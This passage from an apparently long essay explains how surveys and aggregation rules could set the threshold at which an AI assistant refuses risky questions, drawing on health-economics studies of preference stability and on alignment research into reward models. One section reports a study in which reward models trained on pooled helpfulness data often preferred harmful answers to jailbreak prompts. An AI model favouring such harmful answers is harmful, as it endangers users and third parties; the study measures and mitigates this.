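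An indifference option can also cause problems. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2019) surveyed 2,401 people in the United Kingdom for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which gave extra weight to some treatments for people close to death. Respondents decided which of two patients should receive an extra year of life. Without treatment, one would die in a year and the other in five.

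| Version | Treat the patient with one year left | Treat the patient with five years left | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indifference option | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| "I have no preference" | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Both should have an equal chance, as in a coin toss | 27% | 32% | 41% |

In the first version, Shah and colleagues counted people as having no preference if their answer to a follow-up question implied it. When they added an indifference option, treating the patient with one year left went from the most popular choice to the least popular. The wording of the indifference option also changed the answers, although both wordings have the same consequences for the patients.

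Some people may have chosen indifference to save time. It let them skip the difficult follow-up question that came after choosing a patient, and people chose it more often as the survey went on. A refusal survey should remove that incentive by giving everyone a follow-up of similar length. It should also state what choosing indifference would mean in practice, for example "They are equally good, so the developer can release either one."

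Despite these differences, no version of Shah and colleagues' survey found a majority for treating the patient with one year left. NICE could therefore conclude that the survey did not show majority support for extra priority, even though NICE could not tell which patient the public preferred.

### What to do when the versions disagree

Balanced wording can remove some obvious biases. According to *Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles*, studies of public opinion have usually asked who should receive treatment and neglected who should not. A balanced question about refusals would give both totals for each assistant, with ten deaths and 50,000 wrongful refusals under A, and 20 deaths and 10,000 wrongful refusals under B. This avoids treating either assistant as the starting point. It is still only one way to describe the choice, so the test should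 include it as a third version.

If one version clearly confuses people, researchers should drop or redesign it. Lead-time questions, for example, led to inconsistent answers and what *Introducing the composite time trade-off* calls "serious framing effects", so researchers developed a new procedure that treats health states better than being dead differently from those worse than being dead.

When several versions seem equally clear, a developer might average their results. The weights of 2,000 and 8,000 have a geometric mean of 4,000, which is the natural average for ratios. With that weight, the assistant would answer a question that leads to one death per 5,000 people asking. But if the researchers had also tested a slight variation on wording 2 and again found a weight of 8,000, the average would rise to about 5,040, and the assistant would refuse the same question even though the public's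 views were no different.

Averaging also assumes that no version is the right one, but some arguably match the real decision better than others. A developer can leave age out of a self-driving car's software, so a survey about these cars should let people choose to ignore age. An AI assistant can't avoid both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, so a survey that let people choose neither error would describe an assistant that nobody can build. Researchers should give priority to the more realistic version rather than average it with one that misdescribes the choice.

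This argument is less convincing for the two refusal wordings. If Assistant B were already in use, wording 1 would describe the actual change, and if A were in use, wording 2 would. But if people are loss averse, each wording makes them more reluctant to switch from the existing assistant. The weight would then depend on which assistant the developer had already chosen, even though the deaths and delays would be the same. The balanced version is a better basis for the main estimate because it compares the outcomes without favouring the existing assistant.

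Even a realistic and balanced question may not reveal a single true weight. Pinto-Prades and colleagues suggest that people's preferences about health may be too imprecise for any method to find one. A developer should therefore publish the weight from every version of the question, along with the decisions each weight implies. If the weights ranged from 2,000 to 8,000, the public's responses would support refusing questions that lead to one death per 1,000 people asking and answering those that lead to one per 20,000, but they would not settle what to do at one per 5,000. The developer would have to make that decision itself and explain its reasons, without claiming that the public had made it.

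## Testing whether people give the same answer twice

A weight can stay consistent across different wordings and still depend on the day of the survey. To check, researchers ask the same person the same question again and measure response stability, which is how often the answers match.

### Why answers change

Suppose a respondent prefers the assistant that prevents ten deaths on Monday, but prefers the one that saves 40,000 people a day's wait on Thursday. They may have made an error, such as misreading 40,000 as 4,000. They may have had no settled view and formed one each time they were asked, depending on what came to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Or they may have changed their mind for a reason, such as a conversation with a relative who works in palliative care.

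| Cause | Evidence that points to it | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The person corrects the answer when they see it again, or also gets easy questions wrong | Correct or exclude them |
| View built on the spot | Answers go back and forth, mostly on close calls | Keep them, but treat them as weak evidence |
| Considered change of mind | The person gives a reason, and the new answer lasts | Use the later answer |

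If someone answers differently the second time, the two answers are rarely enough to show why. Someone who chooses A, A, A, B, B, B over six sessions may have changed their mind, while someone who chooses A, B, B, A, B, A probably hasn't. The second person may be indifferent between A and B.

Researchers can test for errors more directly. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) asked 626 heart-failure patients to choose one of two medical devices, both of which carried risks and had no benefits, or no device. More than half (340) chose a device. The researchers then gave half of those patients feedback and a chance to revise their choice. A patient who switches may have misread the question, but feedback can also push people towards the answer they think the researchers want.

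### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

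They designed three of the six pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide opinion. They analyzed only the 19 and 52 people who gave at least half of the requested answers. For each person and pair, they calculated the share of answers that went to the patient the person chose more often.

| Repeated pairs | Average stability, first study | Average stability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to be easy | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
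| Designed to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

In the first study, only the pair with the least stable answers divided people. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial cases at about 10–18%, although the averages for the pairs that divided people range from 10% to 14%. The rate was 1% or less on the easy pairs in the second study.

This measure gives higher figures than a simple retest would. Someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

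Misclicks explain little of the instability. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. The amount of information was not clearly a cause, since one easy pair differed on all five features, like the controversial pairs, and its stability was still 99.0%.

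The closeness of the decision best predicted whether people gave the same answer twice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores (stability and the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.43). This pattern fits people being indifferent or forming their views on the spot better than it fits careless errors, but it doesn't prove the cause.

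The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, only about six percentage points more than models of two different people. But models of a simulated person who perfectly followed a fixed rule agreed 88.6% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could come from the difficulty of fitting a model to 60 choices.

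These samples were small and mostly American. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Answers to the repeated pairs changed 6–20% of the time on average, again more often on harder tradeoffs.

The follow-up tried to separate noise from real changes in how people decided. It combined the repeated pairs with models of each session and split people at the median on both measures.

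| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People |
|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models seem to have kept the same approach and wavered on close calls. The 153 in the bottom row changed how much importance they gave different features, perhaps because they were rethinking their views or answering partly at random. People in the top two rows relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle such questions, and that researchers also need people's reasons. The group sizes don't show how common instability is, because splitting at the median puts about half the sample in the unstable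 group however steady everyone is.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

### Retests of people who rate AI answers

AI developers usually ask each rater about a pair of answers only once. One of the few retests is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that use personal information from earlier conversations. Ten participants returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

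| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |

If every choice had a 20% chance of being flipped at random, two choices would match 68% of the time. The true rate is uncertain with only ten people, and the gap between the two rows could easily be due to chance. But the overall figure is not unusual for difficult choices. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated a choice between gambles that they had found almost equally good, and 70.8% of the choices matched. According to that study, reversal rates of up to a third are common.

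After the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" choices. This makes sense for predicting clear preferences, but it would be a mistake in a survey about refusals, where the developer needs the close calls to learn how many wrongful refusals it takes before people switch from one assistant to the other.

Raters can be more consistent when they describe answers than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. The test is coarse, because one point is a quarter of the scale's range, but it suggests that raters' inconsistency doesn't come simply from having to read and compare two texts.

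Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings reflect real preferences before working out how to combine them. They draw on research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people had non-attitudes, meaning they answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. The examples come from PRISM, and each shows one person's scores out of 100 for the same answer on different occasions.

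| Type | Example | Scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact, caused by a fault in the task or how the rater did it | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
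| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political statement | 63, 85 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. We can't tell from these figures how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers left out consistent ratings. The classification depends on their judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. They accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical. Some differences may have been reasonable, because a greeting might score lower when PRISM showed it next to a better one.

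In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more inconsistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them would make a model trained on the ratings stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. They didn't ask anyone the same question twice for this measure, so it doesn't show that the people removed would have changed their answers. Someone who scored every request about self-harm at 95 would look consistent, but someone could look inconsistent for carefully distinguishing a worried parent's question from a dangerous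 one.

The number of flipped verdicts is also hard to interpret. The paper's appendix reports simulated panels of five raters, in which 17 verdicts flipped with only consistent raters and 11 flipped with only inconsistent ones. Verdicts on borderline requests can change whenever the panel changes, so the analysis needed a comparison in which the researchers removed half of the raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve the resulting AI model.

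They also ran a small survey on wording, with 15 people and two pairs of requests that differed only in phrasing. The average harm score shifted by 17.7 points between phrasings, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile if the other 13 people barely changed their scores. The survey is a reason to run a larger test, but it doesn't show how often wording changes AI ratings.

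### How changed answers affect a weight

Random changes can bias a weight as well as make it less precise. Suppose 80% of people prefer Assistant B, but 15% of all answers flip at random, which is close to the rate for controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study. B then gets 85% of the answers from people who prefer it and 15% of the answers from those who don't:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

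The survey shows 71% support instead of 80%. The log odds, which a logit model uses to estimate its coefficients, fall by about 35%, from 1.39 to 0.90.

As with the scale problem, the weight does not change if every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion, so the earlier example would still give a weight of 30.

The weight changes if people are less reliable on one kind of tradeoff than another. Suppose some questions trade harmful answers against waiting time, and others trade wrongful refusals against waiting time. Suppose also that people find the first kind harder, so they change their answers to it more often when asked again. If the coefficient for harmful answers shrinks by 35% and the one for refusals doesn't change, the weight falls from 30 to about 19. The assistant would then refuse a question only if more than one in 20 people asking it would cause harm with the answer, instead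 of one in 31. It would become more permissive because people found the questions about harm difficult, even though they cared about harm just as much.

Varying harmful answers and wrongful refusals in the same questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even if people flip their answers at the same rate on every question, the flips shrink the log odds more on questions where most people agree.

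| True share choosing B | Share observed with 15% flips | Reduction in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 30% |
| 80% | 71% | 35% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 50% |

Researchers who know the flip rate can correct for it. In the first example, (0.71 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) recovers the original 80%. But the correction treats each changed answer as a mistake in reporting a fixed preference. If people were forming their views as they answered, there may be no true 80% to recover.

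The bias can be present even when totals are stable. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, a discrete choice experiment on maternity and depression care, only 57.9% of choices matched when respondents saw the same question again, yet the overall share choosing each option barely changed. This suggests that another survey would give a similar result, but a constant rate of random flips would turn 80% support into about 71% both times.

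Person trade-offs raise a different problem, because people remember or reconstruct which option they prefer more reliably than they do a number. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports that, on a retest, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer about whether they would have a cancer test, but only 14 of 42 gave the same amount they would pay for it. Someone asked about refusals could likewise give a weight of 400 one week and 40,000 the next. Researchers should combine such answers with the geometric mean, which is 4,000 here, rather than the arithmetic mean, which is 20,200.

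### Adding a retest to the refusal survey

For AI preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would raise the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater to judge whether an individual is consistent.

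A public survey with 10 or 15 questions can't include that many. The developer could instead repeat one close call and one easy question for everyone, then invite some respondents back two weeks later. If 300 of them answered the same question again, the developer could estimate the share who gave the same answer to within about five percentage points. Changes on the easy question would suggest inattention, while changes only on the close call would suggest indifference or an unsettled view. The developer could also ask people why their answers changed, although they might invent a reason.

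Researchers running a person trade-off can't rely on the usual correlation between first and second answers. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* explains that respondents may prefer a different group the second time, and so adjust the size of a different group. The protocol instead calls for confidence intervals around the overall results, because decision-makers mainly need to know whether repeating the study would lead to the same conclusion. But a confidence interval from a single session can't show how much people's views change from day to day, so the refusal survey still needs the second session.

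The developer should publish the weight with and without the people whose answers changed, as with people who seem to choose at random. If these people tended to be more tolerant of risk than the rest, dropping them would raise the weight.

### Whether discussion makes answers better

An ordinary retest gives people nothing new to consider. In Robinson and Bryan's *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?* (2013), people answered person trade-offs, discussed them, and answered again. After the discussion, 74% changed their answers, and the average values changed too. Robinson and Bryan interpret this as challenging the idea that people already have health preferences that a survey only has to record.

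If people construct their preferences, there is no special reason to treat their first answer as the real one. ISPOR's *Let's Think for a Minute* (2013), a news release about the study from a professional society for health economics, describes a growing concern that instant answers reflect people's preferences less well than considered ones. It reports that Robinson and Bryan want researchers to change how they run these surveys.

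In *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values* (2019), Karimi, Brazier and Paisley asked 57 people in the United Kingdom to value six health states using time trade-offs. The participants then worked through a booklet about the consequences of illness, discussed it in groups and valued the states again. On average, 75% of people changed their value for a given state, and most of the changes were at least 0.1 on the QALY scale. But increases and decreases largely cancelled out, so no state's average value moved by more than 0.06, and none of the changes in the averages was statistically significant.

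The studies' results may differ because the questions did. Participants in Karimi and colleagues' groups treated their time trade-offs as personal, whereas people have more to argue about when they choose whom to help in a person trade-off. Karimi and colleagues say that people in the earlier study changed their answers partly because they considered what it meant to favour one group of patients over another. Refusal questions also concern other people, so the earlier study is the closer comparison.

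Its 74% figure probably overstates the effect of discussion, though. Karimi and colleagues note that person trade-offs are less stable on retest than time trade-offs, so some people would have changed their answers without any discussion. Random changes should mostly cancel out in a large sample, so the shift in the averages is better evidence that discussion had an effect, but practice with an unfamiliar question could also shift them.

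Whether the new answers are better depends on why people changed them. One participant in Karimi and colleagues' study had assumed that doctors could always control extreme pain, and learned from another member of the group that they can't. If that participant then gave extreme pain a lower value, the new answer would be better by their own standards because it rested on a more accurate belief. In a refusal survey, someone might similarly learn that a one-day wait can leave a dying patient in pain overnight.

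In that study, the researchers counted only three occasions when someone was surprised or heard something they had not considered. Of 33 disagreements, 19 ended with people agreeing to disagree, nine with the group ignoring the disagreement, and five with agreement. Participants also expressed uncertainty 47 times. If people change their numbers after exchanging personal beliefs, the new numbers are not obviously better. A confident speaker could also sway a group without adding any information. Even if discussion improves people's answers, those answers no longer represent the current views of the wider public, which hasn't had the discussion.

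A developer could test these explanations by randomly dividing respondents into three groups. The first would answer again, the second would read facts and arguments alone before answering again, and the third would discuss the same material in small groups before answering again. All three would answer once more two weeks later. There would be good reason to think discussion improved the answers if they became more stable, people could explain what had changed their minds, and separate discussion groups moved in the same direction. But if one discussion group's weight fell from 4,000 to 2,000 and another's rose to 8,000 after hearing the same facts, the result would depend on who was in each group.

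## Combining answers that disagree

People who answer carefully and consistently still disagree with each other, so a developer needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's answers into one set of weights or one decision. Suppose a survey asks three people how many burns are as bad as one broken arm, and they answer 1/4, 1 and 4. The mean is 1.75, so a broken arm seems worse than a burn. If the survey instead asks how many broken arms are as bad as one burn, the same people answer 4, 1 and 1/4. The mean is 1.75 again, but this time a burn seems worse than a broken arm. The median and the geometric mean are 1 whichever way the survey asks the question.

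### What each average assumes

The mean gives contradictory results because changing the unit changes whose answer counts most. Averaging numbers of burns assumes that everyone considers one burn equally bad, so the person who said 4 contributes most of the total. Averaging numbers of broken arms makes the same assumption about one broken arm, so the person who originally said 1/4 contributes most.

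The same problem affects refusals. Suppose three people give weights of 400, 4,000 and 40,000 wrongful refusals per death.

| Rule | Combined weight | One death per 2,000 people asking | One death per 5,000 people asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, counting in refusals | 14,800 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Median | 4,000 | Refuse | Answer |
| Geometric mean | 4,000 | Refuse | Answer |
| Mean, counting in deaths | 1,081 | Answer | Answer |

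For the last row, the developer averages the fraction of a death that each person considers as bad as one refusal (1/400, 1/4,000 and 1/40,000), then converts the average back into refusals per death.

The median has a democratic justification when there is only one weight to set. Each person's weight implies a level of risk at which the assistant should refuse, so whenever the median weight implies refusing a question, a majority favours refusing it. The median can also include people who say that no number of avoided refusals could justify a death, as long as they make up less than half the sample. But it doesn't reflect how far other people's weights are from the middle.

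*Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* (Schneider, 2023) shows how much the choice of average matters for QALY weights, which researchers nearly always calculate as the mean. In a UK survey from the 1990s, 735 people valued a life with extreme pain but no other health problems. The median value was 0.43, but the mean was only 0.24 because some people considered the state far worse than death. Most people (58%) would have preferred a value above the mean. The most common answer was 1, but 90% of people gave a lower value.

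When a survey covers several outcomes, using medians can produce a ranking that most respondents disagree with. In an example from Schneider, two of three people prefer health state 1 to health state 2, yet state 2 ranks higher when medians are used.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Person B | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Person C | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Median weights can also be inconsistent when multiplied. Suppose one person considers 10 one-day waits as bad as a hospital stay and 100 stays as bad as a death, a second says 100 and 10, and a third says 100 and 100. Their weights for a death are 1,000, 1,000 and 10,000 waits, with a median of 1,000, but multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. Geometric means always multiply consistently, which makes them more suitable for a table of several weights. However, extreme answers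 still affect them somewhat and, like the mean, they can't include infinite answers.

Schneider proposes doing without a shared value set. Researchers would use each person's own values to judge a health programme, and the health service would adopt it if a majority of those judgements were favourable. Schneider acknowledges that tiny benefits for a narrow majority could then outweigh large losses for everyone else.

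### Giving everyone's values the same range

Schneider also proposes a rule based on relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's preferences to the same range before adding them up. On the QALY scale, where full health is 1, one person might place the worst health state at −1 and another at 0.5. The first person's values span 2 points and the second's only 0.5, so the first has more influence on the average gap between any two states. Schneider considers this unfair, because a narrow range need not mean that someone cares less about health. A single parent might refuse to give up any years of life in a time trade-off because their children need them, yet be willing to spend all their income on better health.

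Under Schneider's rule, researchers rescale each person's values so that the best state is 1 and the worst is 0, average the rescaled values, and then stretch the result to match the average original range. In a simulation of 10,000 people, 45% considered physical problems worse than mental ones and 55% thought the opposite. The two groups had equally strong preferences relative to their own ranges, but the smaller group had wider ranges. The ordinary mean ranked physical problems as worse, while Schneider's rule ranked mental problems as worse.

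The rule made little difference to the results from real UK data on 2,985 people. Of 243 health states, 156 changed rank, but none by more than six places, and no value changed by more than about 0.04. Even without the rule, people with wider ranges did not clearly have more influence.

For refusals, the rule would set a death at 1 and no harm at 0 for everyone. This is the same as counting in deaths, which gives the lowest weight in the earlier table, 1,081. The person with a weight of 400 dominates the result because 1/400 of a death is much larger than 1/40,000, so giving everyone the same range doesn't guarantee them equal influence. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* proposes another way to put people's health values on a common scale, and describes the choice of which properties such a method should have as "normative and arbitrary". As with exclusion rules, a developer should make that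 choice in advance.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

Developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons also use an aggregation rule, though few chose it deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for every answer.

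Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to the morphine question. Fifty-five rank the full answer first, a partial answer second, and a refusal third. The other 45 rank the partial answer first, the refusal second, and the full answer third.

| Reply | Preferred to full answer | Preferred to partial answer | Preferred to refusal | Borda count | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
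| Partial answer | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers the full answer to either alternative, but the partial answer gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters prefer the partial answer to the full one, but only 45% do. The partial answer may be a good compromise, since nobody ranked it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that Borda counts favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics of the rule think it rewards blandness.

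The result depends on which other replies the raters see. The full answer would win by 55 to 45 without the refusal, and it would also win if the developer's model had written ten nearly identical partial answers. Raters would then compare each partial answer mostly with its near-copies, and it would win about half of those comparisons, so its Borda count would fall to 54%, below the full answer's 55%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

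They also point out that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. Training then favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head comparisons, which in this example is the full answer, so a step that looks like data cleaning would change how the assistant replies.

Pooled comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where 80% of users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If each poorer student gained 10 points from the information and each richer student lost 1 point, including it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving it out, and the reward model would learn to do so. They proved that, however many such comparisons there are, no method can always recover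 the average benefit from them.

They also tested what happens when raters follow different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

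| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Combining the data weighted the two goals against each other in a way that nobody had chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they judged answers by the bottom of that range, the harmful answer scored higher only 13.4% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. Using the bottom of the range favours caution wherever raters disagree, which is also a value judgement.

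### How much a pooled rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss from pooling can be. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could give people to the average benefit of the model a training method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people could get, on average, half the benefit the best model would give them.

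The analysis assumes that people choose between answers with some randomness, and a number β measures how reliably they pick the one they prefer. When β is 5, someone who would get the maximum benefit of 1 from one answer and none from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Suppose answer A has a benefit of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for the rest, while every other answer has a benefit of 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for the rest. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority, which is close to indifferent, chooses it about 38% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons and looks no better than the other answers, even though its average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

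Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2, or about 2.5 in this case. Nash learning achieves that limit by training a model to produce a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix in head-to-head comparisons. The distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β because of how the method interacts with the penalty for drifting from the original model.

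These worst cases don't show how much today's models lose. The method with the best guarantee also isn't always the best choice. In the morphine example, Nash learning would always give the full answer, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. If the 45 raters who ranked it last cared much more than the other 55, the partial answer would do more good on average.

Real reward models can fail in another way because they calculate scores from features of the text and can't set each answer's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the Bradley–Terry model and many similar ones can then break basic rules of voting, such as unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per warning,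 and raters dislike warnings in most conversations. It will subtract points for a warning about morphine even if every rater wanted that one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that failures can occur even when each person's own preferences fit the model's formula.

Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that avoids these failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the Bradley–Terry model, but leaves open how to run it efficiently with many answers. The simple logit model for the refusal survey also adds up features with fixed weights, so researchers should check that it never reverses a choice on which nearly everyone agreed.

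Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, which one comparison per person cannot reveal. In the example with answer A, researchers who could link each person's choices would see that a fifth of people chose A almost every time. Discrete choice experiments already record which choices came from the same person, and developers could do the same in their preference data by giving each rater an anonymous code.

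### Answers meant to sway the result

People who know how a developer will combine their answers may misreport them. In the morphine example, the 55 raters who want the full answer could pretend to prefer a refusal to the partial answer. If 36 of them did, the partial answer's Borda count would fall from 72.5% to 54.5%, and the full answer would win.

The mean is even easier to manipulate. If 999 people give a weight of 4,000 and one person answers 40 million, the mean rises to about 44,000. The geometric mean rises only to about 4,037, and the median doesn't move. If the median is used, someone whose true weight is 40,000 gains nothing by answering 40 million, because both answers are above it.

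*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody can benefit from lying. In one, people in effect vote on each choice the AI system will face, and only which option they prefer counts, not how strongly they prefer it. In another, called random dictatorship, the developer picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Both rules work if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

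A rule that ignores exaggerated strength of feeling must also ignore sincere strength of feeling. For a single refusal weight, this drawback of the median seems acceptable. A developer could report the geometric mean next to the median, since a large gap between them would show that people on one side of the median hold much more extreme views than people on the other.

### One set of weights or several

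A developer could avoid some of these problems by offering several versions of its assistant, perhaps with a separate set of weights for each group that latent class analysis finds. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing models already offer enough variety. The researchers gave American adults ten scenarios, one for each pair of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little savings wants a letter of resignation after a bad day at work. The AI system can first talk through the user's finances and options, which the researchers count as helpfulness, or simply write the letter, which they count as autonomy.

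Participants saw each scenario twice, with the options reversed the second time. The 1,649 people in the analysis made the same choice both times in 79% of pairs, and took longer over the pairs where they switched. Mitic and colleagues dropped the switched pairs and calculated the share of the remaining choices that went to each value. They then put the same scenarios, in 21 different wordings, to 27 AI models from six developers and kept the 23 most consistent.

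| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first | Highest share in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 39% |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 33% |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 16% |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 26% |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 38% |

About 37% of participants put autonomy or helpfulness first, but none of the 23 models did. The models' default behaviour was therefore much less varied than people's choices, although users may be able to change it with instructions.

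The percentages are less reliable than they appear. Each pair of values had only one scenario, so a person's view of helpfulness against autonomy rests on a single resignation letter. Someone who chose to write the letter because they thought it was the most helpful thing to do would count as favouring autonomy. The 32.6% who put safety first also depends partly on how the analysis broke ties. With at most ten choices per person, a value that ranks first without a tie must lead by at least ten percentage points, but the average lead in this group was 7.9, so at least a fifth of the group must have had a tie for first place. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so even a respondent who always chose it could give it no more than 40% of their choices. The design therefore guarantees the result, stressed by Mitic and colleagues, that no model gives any value more than half of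 its choices.

The trilemma in the paper's title is a conflict between three aims: keeping the number of versions small, giving each person the version that suits them best, and making sure that no group of users loses much more than another. A developer with fewer versions than groups has to leave some group without its own version. To measure the losses, Mitic and colleagues multiply a person's share for each value by the model's share and add up the results. They then compare this total with the highest any model could reach.

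| Versions available | Average loss | Loss for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 models | 0.140 | 0.201 |
| Pure honesty and pure autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Pure safety, honesty and autonomy | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| The three that best protect the worst-served group | 0.045 | 0.093 |

The menu in the last row is slightly worse for the average person than the one in the third row, but it more than halves the loss for the worst-served group. Choosing between the two is the same kind of equity judgement that the health surveys measure.

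The sizes of the losses depend on the linear formula, which oddly favors a model that puts all its weight on a person's top value over one that matches all their priorities. For someone whose choices went 40% to autonomy, 30% to safety, 20% to honesty, 10% to helpfulness and none to equity, a model with the same five shares scores 0.30, while a model that puts all its weight on autonomy scores 0.40. Mitic and colleagues repeated the analysis with a formula that rewards similarity. They still found the existing models too narrow, but the best small menu then consisted of three blends of values instead of pure types. That result is more believable, so the advantage of the two pure versions over all 23 models should not guide a product decision.

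### Which decisions need one answer

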